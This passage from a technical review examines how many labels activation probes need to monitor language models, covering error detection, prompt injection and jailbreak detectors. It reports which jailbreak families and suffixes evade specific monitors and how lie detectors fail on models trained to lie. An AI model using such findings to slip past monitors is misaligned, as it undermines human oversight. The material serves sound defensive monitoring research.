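| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.16 | 2,388 | 11,000 | 2,800 | 88,000 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.22 | 3,427 | 16,000 | 790 | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.21 | 2,135 | 61,000 | 1,400 | 20,000 |

The label counts in the last three columns are measurements. General harm and jailbreak use mostly the same requests, but wrapping them in jailbreak text raises the count from 330 to 61,000 on the 7B model. Estimating a jailbreak monitor's needs from plain harmful requests could therefore give a count that is too low by two orders of magnitude. Progress on policy violation may be slow because its labels mix human votes, listed categories and the outputs of other language models.

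The second law has the wrong shape for general harm and prompt injection, where error falls quickly at first and then very slowly. For a target of 0.05 on general harm with the 7B model, the law gives about 700 labels, but the measured number is 19,000. Wu and Wei also fitted a version with one more constant, a steepness g, in which the fraction becomes B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g). For general harm, g is 0.42, and the estimate rises to about 16,000. Anyone who uses the laws on a new task should therefore fit g as well and keep it if it is clearly below 1.

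On truth pairs, B also varies by model family, from 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5. At 8 billion parameters, the half-way point is therefore about 140 labels for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5, so a value of B taken from another family can be wrong by a factor of eight.

For small label budgets, the choice of probe matters most. The all-layer probe has many more weights to fit, and on truth pairs the last-token probe beats it at every Qwen2.5 size when labels are few. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC is 0.28 higher. Its half-way point is 15 labels on that model, compared with 240 for the all-layer probe, and about 100 on the 7B model, compared with 2,100. The claim that probes start near chance on minimal pairs therefore holds for the all-layer probe on truth pairs, but not for the last-token probe on a large model.

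The all-layer probe starts to outperform the single-layer probe at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its lead is 0.08 on the smallest model but under 0.005 on the two largest. Similarly, when Wu and Wei gave the single-layer probe learned weights over the last 64 tokens, it did worse with 100 labels but better with 10,000. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made no real difference even at a million labels.

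### A procedure for a new model

1. Choose at least three smaller models from the same family as the target, and preferably four or more that span a factor of ten in size. On pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the fitted α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. It settled once the span reached about ten.
2. Run the same labelled texts through each model and train probes at several label counts, with a few random draws at each. Score them all on one separate test set.
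3. Fit A and α to the errors at the largest label count, then B (and g if needed) to all the errors.
4. Compute the target model's floor. If the desired error lies above it, solve for D.

The fit in the second step requires labels, often thousands, so a builder must collect some before making the estimate. Because the labels describe the text and not the model, the same off-policy examples can be used for the small models and the large one. The procedure therefore mainly tells a builder whether the labels already collected will be enough. If the failure only appears in text that each model writes itself, the builder has to label each model's output separately, which removes most of the reduction in labelling work.

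Wu and Wei tested the procedure by predicting the error of the next larger model in a family from the smaller ones. At the largest label count, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of the 72 cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Extending a straight line through the two largest known models gave a prediction within 0.02 in 54% of cases. The procedure was more accurate when more model sizes were known. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three known models, and 10 of 12 were with six.

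Those figures are for the floor, which matters least to someone with a few hundred labels. Across whole curves, starting at 32 labels, only 47% of 702 predictions were accurate to within 0.02.

The laws also help a team choose which model to probe. Suppose it has 10,000 labels and wants an error of 0.13 on truth pairs. Fitted on Qwen2.5 models up to 7B, the laws predict that the 7B model needs 14,900 labels and the 14B model needs 7,230. Wu and Wei estimate the compute needed to process the training examples by multiplying the number of parameters, in billions, by the number of labels. This gives 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model, and the measurements confirm that the larger model needs less compute. However, the predicted label count for the 7B model was too low, since that model needed 16,000 labels just to reach an error of 0.15.

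Following the laws led to the cheaper option in 73% of 45 such decisions. Moving to the larger model once the current curve flattened did so in 58%, and two formulas adapted from research on language-model training did so in 38% and 44%. Wu and Wei counted only cases in which both options reached the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other, so closer decisions would presumably go wrong more often. Their cost measure also leaves out the price of a label and the expense of running a larger model afterwards. A team that must monitor a particular deployed model cannot switch to a larger one.

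To choose between the two probes, a builder fits the laws to each and finds where the predicted curves cross. For truth pairs on Qwen2.5-32B, fits on the smaller models predicted a crossing at 9,300 labels, and the actual crossing was at 9,100. The last-token probe is better below that number. Over 200 random combinations of model and label count across the six tasks, this method picked the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time, compared with 68% for a fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels. Wrong picks raised probe error by only 0.006 on average, so a team with a few hundred labels can use the last-token probe without doing the calculation.

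### Estimating from the kinds of example

Wu and Wei's method requires several smaller models and a large labelled dataset. Checkervarty offers an estimate that needs only the model to be monitored and a generated training set. The estimate is based on learning curves for three monitoring tasks on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google: recognising high-stakes conversations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction.

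Checkervarty summarised each curve by its half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe reaches half of its eventual improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes conversations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

Each task covers several kinds of conversation. For example, an assistant can fail to follow an instruction by refusing for no reason or by continuing to answer from an old document after the user has supplied a new one. When all the training examples were of the kind being tested, the half-gain size was only 7 to 11 synthetic examples for all three tasks. Training on one kind of high-stakes conversation also taught the probe to recognise the other kinds, but training on one kind of instruction failure helped much less with recognising the others.

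The estimate works as follows. The builder lists the K kinds of conversation the monitor must handle, has a language model write examples of each, and labels them by kind. The builder then trains a probe on each kind, tests it on the others, and calls the resulting AUROC T. The half-gain size for the whole mixture is the size for a single kind multiplied by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the kinds substitute perfectly for each other, T and R are both 1. If a probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the others, T is 0.5 and R is K, so every kind needs its own full set of labels. High-stakes conversations had four kinds and a T of 0.98, which gives an R of 1.1. The measured value was about 1. Instruction following had six kinds and a T of 0.80, which gives an R of 3, but the measured value was about 5. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test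 sets of real examples and 8 of 13 test sets of generated ones.

However, a probe that has achieved only half the gain is still unfinished. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the high-stakes probes' AUROC by at most 0.024 but lowered one instruction probe's by 0.21. The formula is better for predicting which of two monitors will need more data than for estimating exactly how many examples either will need.

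Checkervarty's numbers are far smaller than most of those for minimal pairs, probably mainly because the examples were easier. A generated high-stakes conversation differs from an ordinary one in much more than a few words. A few dozen examples of each kind may be enough if most harmless messages in the monitor's traffic look nothing like the failure. If the monitor has to tell an attack from legitimate work on the same subject, the minimal-pair numbers are a safer guide.

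### Where the estimates stop applying

All six datasets in Wu and Wei's study are half positive and half negative, so the 7,230 labels in the example above include about 3,600 failures. Someone with 20 known failures and a million harmless messages cannot use the learning curves to estimate how many labels they need, because the laws have no separate terms for positives and negatives.

AUROC is also a lenient measure. In the toy model, a probe error of 0.13 corresponds to a detection rate of only 23% at a 1% false-positive rate, and an error of 0.05 corresponds to 50%. Only three of the six tasks reached an error of 0.05 with any Qwen2.5 model. Wu and Wei refitted the laws to the share of failures missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the laws fit about as well as they did for AUROC. But they were fitting curves they had already measured, so a builder who needs a low false-positive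 rate should repeat the whole procedure using the share of failures missed at that rate.

The gap between training and test data is small. For general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection, Wu and Wei kept each pair wholly in training or wholly in testing, but the same wrappers appear in both. Classifying text in a wrapper that appeared hundreds of times in training is easier than classifying a newly invented attack. The tests for truth and sycophancy are stricter, because their sentences state kinds of fact that are absent from the training set. This may partly explain why truth needs so many labels.

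Laws fitted on base models may overestimate the number of labels needed for deployed assistants, whose further training seems to make truth easier to read from their activations. Wu and Wei compared the assistant and base versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, using the last-token probe. The laws fitted on base models overestimated the error of the assistant versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. The fitted B fell from 281 to 16, which would put the half-way point for the 7B model at about six labels, fewer than Wu and Wei tried. They have not repeated the comparison with the all-layer probe or on the other tasks.

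None of the six tasks involves a model that deceives anyone on purpose. Even the false sentences and the sycophantic replies are off-policy. Some evidence suggests that the benefit of size extends to lies a model is prompted to tell. *Did you lie?* tested four lie detectors on 31 models and found that all four improved as the models became more capable. But on 13 models trained to lie, the detectors based on activations or on the model's output probabilities dropped from a balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.50 is guessing.) A label estimate for prompted lies therefore can't be relied on for a model that learned to lie in training.

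## Labels needed to detect wrong answers

Wrong answers are the easiest failure to label, because a short program can usually check the model's replies against an answer key. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) labelled about 24,000 training answers from each of three models this way. For factual questions, their program searched the reply for the reference answer. For school mathematics, the prompt told the model to finish with "Final answer:" and a number, which the program compared with the answer key. These labels are on-policy, meaning that they apply to the model's own replies, whereas Wu and Wei's truth curve used template sentences.

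Automatic graders make mistakes. In the data behind *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the grader marked correct answers as wrong when the model wrote "true" and the key had "yes", or when the key used letters for true and false. It also marked an answer wrong whenever it couldn't parse it. A probe trained on such labels learns partly to detect unusual formatting. A few bad labels may do little harm among thousands, but they matter when only 30 answers are marked wrong, so someone building a monitor with few labels should read every answer marked wrong.

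### Disagreement as a label

If there is no answer key, the builder can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. Semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. It is 0.80 in this example, and would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A second language model groups the answers by checking whether they imply each other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one meaning.

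Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict this disagreement from the activations of a single answer. They computed semantic entropy for 2,000 questions with short answers, or 1,000 with sentence-long ones, and split the values into high and low at the point that minimized the variation within the two groups. They then trained the probes to tell the groups apart, so no one had to label answers as right or wrong. Training on 2,000 questions requires generating 20,000 extra answers, but the finished probe needs only one answer per question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

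Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with others trained on the same number of correctness labels. On questions from the training dataset, the average difference in AUROC ranged across language models from 0.020 in favour of correctness labels to 0.028 in favour of disagreement labels. On datasets absent from training, the probes trained on disagreement labels scored 0.022 to 0.105 higher. One explanation they offer is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Sampling ten answers at the time of use still detected errors better than either kind of probe.

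Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, found a larger gap when they tested both kinds of label on three models and four datasets. The semantic entropy probes averaged an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for a small neural network trained on correctness. If the model wrongly answers Sydney ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero and the answer becomes a negative example. Disagreement labels therefore train a probe to detect guessing but not consistent mistakes. A builder also still needs some correctness labels to measure how many wrong answers the probe catches.

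### Weak supervision and unlabelled answers

Weak supervision means training on labels from rules or models known to be imperfect. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had Llama-2-7B answer questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. They labelled each reply in two ways. Under a set of rules, they accepted a reply if it contained the reference answer, if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 with that of the reference answer, or if the model declined to answer an unanswerable question. They also used Mistral-7B to classify whether the passage supported the reply, and trained their probes on those classifications.

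With 10,500 labelled replies for training and model selection, the AUROC on 5,000 further replies ranged from 0.74 for a small network given averaged activations to 0.86 for a transformer given all layers and tokens. The test labels came from the same automatic pipeline as the training labels, with no human check. If Mistral-7B consistently mislabels some kind of reply, a probe that makes the same errors is scored as correct. The AUROC therefore measures agreement with the labelling method, and the true detection rate could be lower.

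Many automatic labels can also produce a worse probe than a smaller set that matches the task. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) wanted to detect replies that a retrieved document doesn't support. Probes trained on 15,090 replies in which people had marked the unsupported passages reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. Probes trained on 100,000 to 429,000 question-and-answer examples, labelled by word overlap with a reference answer, reached only 0.64 to 0.72. The two sets of probes also differed in several other ways, for example in that the second set never saw the retrieved documents. After the researchers removed the largest difference in how they fitted the probes, a gap of 0.08 to 0.21 remained.

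In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) started with a few trusted labels and otherwise relied on unlabelled answers.

1. Add one trainable vector to the activations at an intermediate layer. Train it on 32 labelled answers so that, at the final layer, right answers gather around one centre and wrong answers around another.
2. Give each unlabelled answer a provisional label according to how close it lies to each centre, while keeping the overall share of wrong answers equal to the share among the labelled ones.
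3. Add the 128 most confident cases to the training set and train again.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method reached an AUROC of 0.842 with Llama-3.1-8B, using 32 labelled answers plus unlabelled ones. Using only the 32 labelled answers gave 0.809, and labelling the whole training set, roughly 500 answers, gave 0.855. Eight labels were too few. On three other datasets, the AUROC with 64 labels was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC with full labelling.

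The true label count is higher, because Park and colleagues used another 100 labelled answers for validation. The second step also relies on the labelled answers being a random sample. If half of all answers are wrong, a random sample of 32 estimates that share with a standard error of nine percentage points, and a sample chosen to contain plenty of errors would make the estimate less accurate still. When Lee and colleagues ran the method on texts supplied by a dataset, which it was not designed for, it averaged only 0.71.

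### How far a single direction goes

Lee and colleagues studied how simple an error probe can be. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from HaluEval's dialogue set and 5,848 from FaithDial, another collection of dialogues. The datasets supply both the factual and the hallucinated texts, so the examples are off-policy. Each model processes the text, and the probe takes the activation at the text's last token as input.

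The difference of means alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The classes were about 1.5 standard deviations apart along this direction, and the toy model's formula gives an AUROC of 0.86 for that separation. The direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variation in the activations. Adding four more directions raised the AUROC to 0.891, compared with 0.952 for the strongly penalised logistic probe using all dimensions. A neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of the logistic probe on every combination, so allowing a curved boundary between the classes made almost no difference.

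When Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. A logistic probe would give this result on any dataset, even one where most of the useful signal lay in other directions, so it doesn't support their conclusion that this direction is necessary. Removing the direction makes the two classes' training averages equal. The first training step follows the difference between those averages, so it has length zero, and weights of zero are already the best solution. The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is better evidence about the signal, and it shows that the other directions matter a good deal.

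The most useful result for a small label budget is that a probe restricted to three directions beat the full probe with 200 labels or fewer. The directions come from partial least squares, which compresses each activation to a few numbers, called components, before fitting. With two classes, the first direction is the difference between the class means. The method then subtracts whatever the first component predicts from the activations and finds the direction in the remainder that varies most closely with the label. It finds the third direction the same way. The final probe fits three weights and a bias instead of about 4,000 weights.

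The full probe leads from 500 labels on because compression limits the score a probe can reach, and with that many labels this limit matters more than noise in the fitted weights. With all the training data, two components reached 0.910, five reached 0.941, and the full probe reached 0.952, so compression lowers the score by 0.01 to 0.04 when labels are plentiful. Below 200 labels, noise in the full probe's thousands of fitted weights lowers its score by more than that.

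Lee and colleagues also tested ways to choose a layer without labels. The middle layer averaged 0.941, close to the 0.952 of the best layer chosen after seeing the results, while the last layer averaged 0.918. A builder with 100 labels can therefore use the middle layer and keep the labels for fitting and testing.

### What happens on another dataset

These results hold within each dataset. Directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.12. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions would average about 0.01, so the datasets share something, but very little. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. The cosine of 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA supports this, but the halves also share their format and the way people wrote the false answers, so the direction may be partly specific to the dataset.

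They then took Mistral-7B probes trained on one dataset and adapted them with 500 labelled examples from another. The mean AUROC after adaptation was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset, and the best of the six transfers reached 0.746. Lee and colleagues write that the probe "rapidly recovers performance", but this overstates the recovery, because adaptation reached less than half of the in-domain probe's advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5). In the toy model, an AUROC of 0.703 corresponds to a detection rate of 6% at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.931 corresponds to 41%. They also report no comparison with a new probe trained on only the same 500 examples, so training on the first dataset may not have helped.

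The direction learned from paired texts transferred even less well to the model's own answers. It scored only 0.477 there, and its cosine with the direction computed from the generated answers was −0.10. A probe may still be able to detect errors in generated answers, but easily produced pairs of true and false texts cannot replace labelled answers from the model itself.

### Answers in the model's own words

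Probes trained on generated answers work, but less well than results on paired texts suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the network trained on correctness scored between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model and dataset. Their own method, which tracks how each layer updates the activations, scored between 0.73 and 0.84.

Mrykhin and Malykh found a similar range with linear probes on Qwen3 models of three sizes. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on Gemma-3-12B, in which they trained the probe on two of the datasets and tested it on the third.

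| Dataset | Training labels | 0.6B model | 8B model | 32B model | Dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6,473 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| MedQA (medical multiple choice) | 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Even with thousands of correct labels, none of these probes scored above 0.82, and all of them were close to guessing on an unfamiliar dataset. Mrykhin and Malykh propose inserting a few trained vectors into the model's input. This raised scores on familiar data, for example from 0.76 to 0.87 on TriviaQA with the 32B model, but scores on unfamiliar data reached at most 0.63. More labels of the same kind would probably not have closed that gap.

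Rathmayr and colleagues got better results with human-labelled replies, and one labelled set worked for several models. Their probe uses the activations of a separate "observer" model that reads the document, the question and the finished reply, so the builder does not need new labels when the model that writes the replies changes. Leaving one of the six writing models out of training changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

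The probe on the largest observer overfit even with 15,090 labels. With the default penalty and all dimensions, its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training data and 0.80 on the test data. Either a stronger penalty or a projection to 512 dimensions raised the test AUROC to about 0.89. Pooling the six writing models also inflates that figure, because some hallucinate far more than others and a probe can score higher by recognising their style. When AUROC was calculated separately for each model and then averaged, it was 0.857.

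On another benchmark, HaluEval, the same probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The training set contained summaries but no dialogue, so training on a type of task was not enough to make the probes work well on another dataset's version of it.

### Errors in reasoning

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the whole solution can be labelled by checking its final answer against the answer key. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes for nine models on solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. Each probe reads the last token and predicts whether the final answer is wrong. In cross-validation, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across the models. For Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 0.956 on 200 new problems, and 20 training problems were enough to reach that score.

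A probe can score well on this test by recognising hard problems, without detecting whether a solution is wrong. Yuan and colleagues checked this by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3B model, 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The wrong ones scored 0.55 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. Across four models, the same conversion gives AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69. Most of the 0.956 therefore seems to come from telling hard problems from easy ones.

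Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they used the probe to pick the best of twelve solutions from the 3B model, the chosen answers were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for taking the most common answer. The probe's score also varied with the test set, and was only 0.80 on another set of 89 solutions.

A difficulty detector could still be used to send hard problems to a stronger model before the first model has finished. After only the first step of a solution, the 3B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Twenty labelled problems may be enough for this purpose, but they don't produce a monitor that can identify which attempt failed.

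Finding the faulty step takes more data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* describes one probe trained on 144,000 solutions and another trained on 22,877 incorrect solutions to identify a particular step. In the first probe's training data, every step takes the label of the final answer. This avoids labelling steps individually, but it also marks the sound early steps of a failed solution as positive examples.

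### What counts as few

For errors of one known kind, 30 to 200 training labels can be enough to build a useful probe. Here, "one kind" means one model, one type of question, one answer format and examples from the same source as the monitor's traffic. At the lower end of that range, the method must also learn from unlabelled answers. With 100 to 200 labels, a three-component probe at the middle layer is a reasonable choice. In either case, validation and testing need their own labels. Park and colleagues used 100 validation answers, three times the size of their training set.

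None of these studies supports a single label count for errors in general, because the count depends on how many kinds of question the monitor must cover. Under Checkervarty's formula from the last section, if a probe trained on other kinds of question scores about 0.54 on a new kind, as Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probes did on average, three kinds need about 2.8 times as many labels as one. Each kind therefore needs nearly a full set of its own, and labels for these kinds barely help with one the builder has not thought of.

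Because the labels are cheap, a builder can often meet this requirement by collecting several hundred graded answers for each kind of question that has an answer key. Requests for advice or summaries usually have no answer key. For these, the builder can sample repeated answers to real user requests and use the disagreement among them as the training label. This method misses mistakes the model makes consistently, so the builder can then pay people to label a smaller set that includes them.

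## Labels needed to detect jailbreaks and harmful requests

A monitor for wrong answers needs nearly a full set of labels for each kind of question. Jailbreaks make this problem harder because attackers choose the monitor's inputs and can use ones it was never trained on. Public collections supply plenty of positive examples, but it is harder to decide what the label should record and to cover future attacks.

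### Three targets that need different labels

"Jailbreak detection" can mean detecting any of three things. A user who plainly asks how to make a bomb has made a harmful request, even if the model refuses. A prompt designed to get past safety training is an attempted jailbreak, whether or not it works. A jailbreak has succeeded only if the model gives a harmful answer.

| Target | What the label records | How to get a label |
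|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Whether the user asks for something harmful | Judge the request |
| Attempted jailbreak | Whether the text contains an attack | Know where the text came from |
| Successful jailbreak | Whether this model gave a harmful answer | Run the model and grade the answer |

A builder can reuse labels for harmful requests and jailbreak attempts with any model, but a label for a successful jailbreak applies only to the model that gave the answer. Successful examples can also take many attempts to collect. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) made 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five models. The median method worked 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, so a builder using that method would need about 25 attempts for each positive example. Probes applied to the last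 token of the prompt predicted success with over 80% accuracy on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two.

Whether a jailbreak succeeded is also hard to grade. Kirch and colleagues used HarmBench's automatic grader, a language model, and found that it agreed well with human judgements. But when *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 answers that HarmBench had marked as harmful, only 3 met its stricter standard of actionable harm. A probe trained on the grader's labels may learn to predict those labels more than real danger.

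The same distinction applies to prompt injection, where the attack sits in outside material. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained one probe to detect whether an injection was present and another to predict whether the model would obey it. Both probes read attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each part of the input, instead of activations. The two sets of probe weights were nearly perpendicular, so labels for one target are a poor substitute for labels for the other. On one task with Qwen3-8B, 322 of 500 injections failed even when the developer's instructions included no special protection, and all 500 failed with the two most protective sets of instructions. A builder using those instructions would have plenty of positive examples for training the first probe but none for the second.

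### How developers train probes for deployment

Developers can avoid labelling by hand if a language model writes the examples. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on about 70,000 prompts generated by Claude. Half were requests for information about biological weapons and half were harmless, with labels based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers disguised many of the prompts with known jailbreaks, so the probes were trained to detect harmful requests with or without a jailbreak.

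The test set for the probes contained about 6,500 harmful prompts, some of which used attacks absent from training. The best linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Retraining only the monitored model's final layer worked better and matched a separate classifier that needs about a quarter as much compute to run as the monitored model. The tests did not include attackers who were trying to defeat these particular classifiers.

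The classifiers with retrained final layers had much higher loss on examples like the training data than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test. Anyone choosing between these candidate monitors using validation examples from the same generator as the training data would therefore have ranked them wrongly.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues extended the approach to whole exchanges, including the model's answer. Their all-layer probe produces a new score after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. It works as follows:

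1. At each token, join the activations from all layers into one long vector and compute w·h + b.
2. Smooth this value over recent tokens, so that one odd token is unlikely to trigger an alarm. Training uses the average of the last 16 tokens, and the finished probe uses a running average.
3. During training, compute the cross-entropy penalty at every token, but give most weight to tokens where the averaged value is high.

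Because of the weighting in step 3, a token-by-token probe can be trained with only one label per exchange. A harmful exchange may start with a long harmless passage, and an unweighted penalty would train the probe to treat that passage as suspicious. Suppose the averaged values at three points in an exchange are −2, −1 and 3. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the value, which gives weights of 0.007, 0.018 and 0.976. If the exchange is harmful, the penalty depends almost entirely on the third point. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

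The probe takes very little computation to run. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The attack success rate was also lowest when the probe read every layer. It was about 1.4% on roughly 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people hired to attack the system), with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

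Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about 25% of their exchanges and found that adding more did not improve it. They describe the training set only as a share, so it is unclear how many labels the probe needed to reach that plateau. The additional exchanges also came from the same generator, and new kinds of attack might still have helped.

On live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. A false-positive rate near 5% would be too high for a probe that blocked users directly, but here a false alarm only triggers a second check. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the full system and found one serious weakness. These results are good evidence that probes can help protect a deployed model, at least when the subject is narrow, such as weapons of mass destruction, and the developer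 can generate data in bulk and pay for red-teaming.

### Detection by attack family

Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens with a more modest training set and a fixed budget for false alarms. They ran four detectors that use a model's internal signals on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks:

- **MTK** compares a prompt's activations with those of labelled reference prompts.
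- **GradSafe** compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's weights.
- **HiddenDetect** looks for activations associated with refusal.
- **A linear probe** is trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, the same ones MTK uses as references.

The malicious training prompts came from three general collections of harmful prompts, not from the twelve attack families, so the probe was trained mainly on harmful requests and tested on attempted jailbreaks.

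Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set each threshold to allow 5% false positives. On real user prompts from another dataset, ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was between 12% and 27% for MTK, depending on the model, and between 12% and 20% for the linear probe. Chance variation in a sample of 200 would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Setting MTK's threshold with 200 real user prompts instead led to fewer false positives, so the main problem was the kind of negative example. The Dolly prompts had also served as benign references and training examples, which made them unusually easy to recognise as harmless.

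A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught 95% of attacks with the Dolly threshold but 71% with a threshold set on real user prompts. Detection fell much further when thresholds were set on real user prompts with a stricter budget of 1%. The table gives averages over the twelve families.

| Model | Linear probe, AUROC | Linear probe, detection at 1% | MTK, AUROC | MTK, detection at 1% |
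|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 36.3% | 0.935 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 41.6% | 0.962 | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 28.6% | 0.943 | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 18.8% | 0.912 | 36.9% |

No internal detector caught more than 41.6% on any model, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962. In the toy model, an AUROC of 0.938 corresponds to a detection rate of 44% at 1% false positives, close to the linear probe's result on Llama-3. An AUROC of 0.962 corresponds to 57%, but MTK, which had that AUROC, caught only 17%. Its scores must be distributed quite differently from the toy model's bell curves, so a builder cannot work out its detection rate from its AUROC.

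The averages also conceal large differences between families. These are MTK's detection rates for five of the twelve, at the 5% budget:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| DrAttack | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| PAIR | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |

The AUROC is at least 0.85 in every cell of this table. On Llama-3, the AUROC for SAA is 0.918, which would correspond to 63% detection in the toy model, but MTK caught only one prompt in 500. Some misses depend on small differences in the threshold. On Llama-2, a threshold that raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised SAA detection from 11% to 100%.

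All the published SAA prompts contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues applied the attack to 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed only the suffix at the end of each prompt, MTK caught 94% and 97%, so the suffix caused most of the misses on these two models.

The linear probe missed almost every SAA prompt on three models and about half on Mistral. A much simpler check, which measures how improbable the text is, caught all of them on three models at the 1% budget. This check caught at most 17% of prompts on average across the twelve families, so it cannot replace a probe, but it can catch the SAA prompts that the probe misses, and it needs no labelled attacks.

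### Replacing 200 reference prompts

MTK does not fit a weight vector, so its reference prompts affect its scores directly. At each layer, it sorts 1,600 labelled references by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the k nearest benign ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious references closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest benign one. If k is 3 and the nearest references are, in order, benign, malicious, benign and benign, the benign ones have ranks 1, 3 and 4, and r is 2.67. With no malicious references among them, r would be 2. An outlier detector then checks whether the values of r across the layers look unusual for a harmless prompt.

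On the three models where MTK did badly against SAA, the attack prompts had fewer malicious references nearby than ordinary harmless prompts did. They looked unusually harmless, but were rarely unusual enough to cross the threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with SAA examples that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to meet the 5% budget each time and averaged the results over three sets of references. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

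| Model | Original references | 200 ordinary replacements | 200 SAA replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

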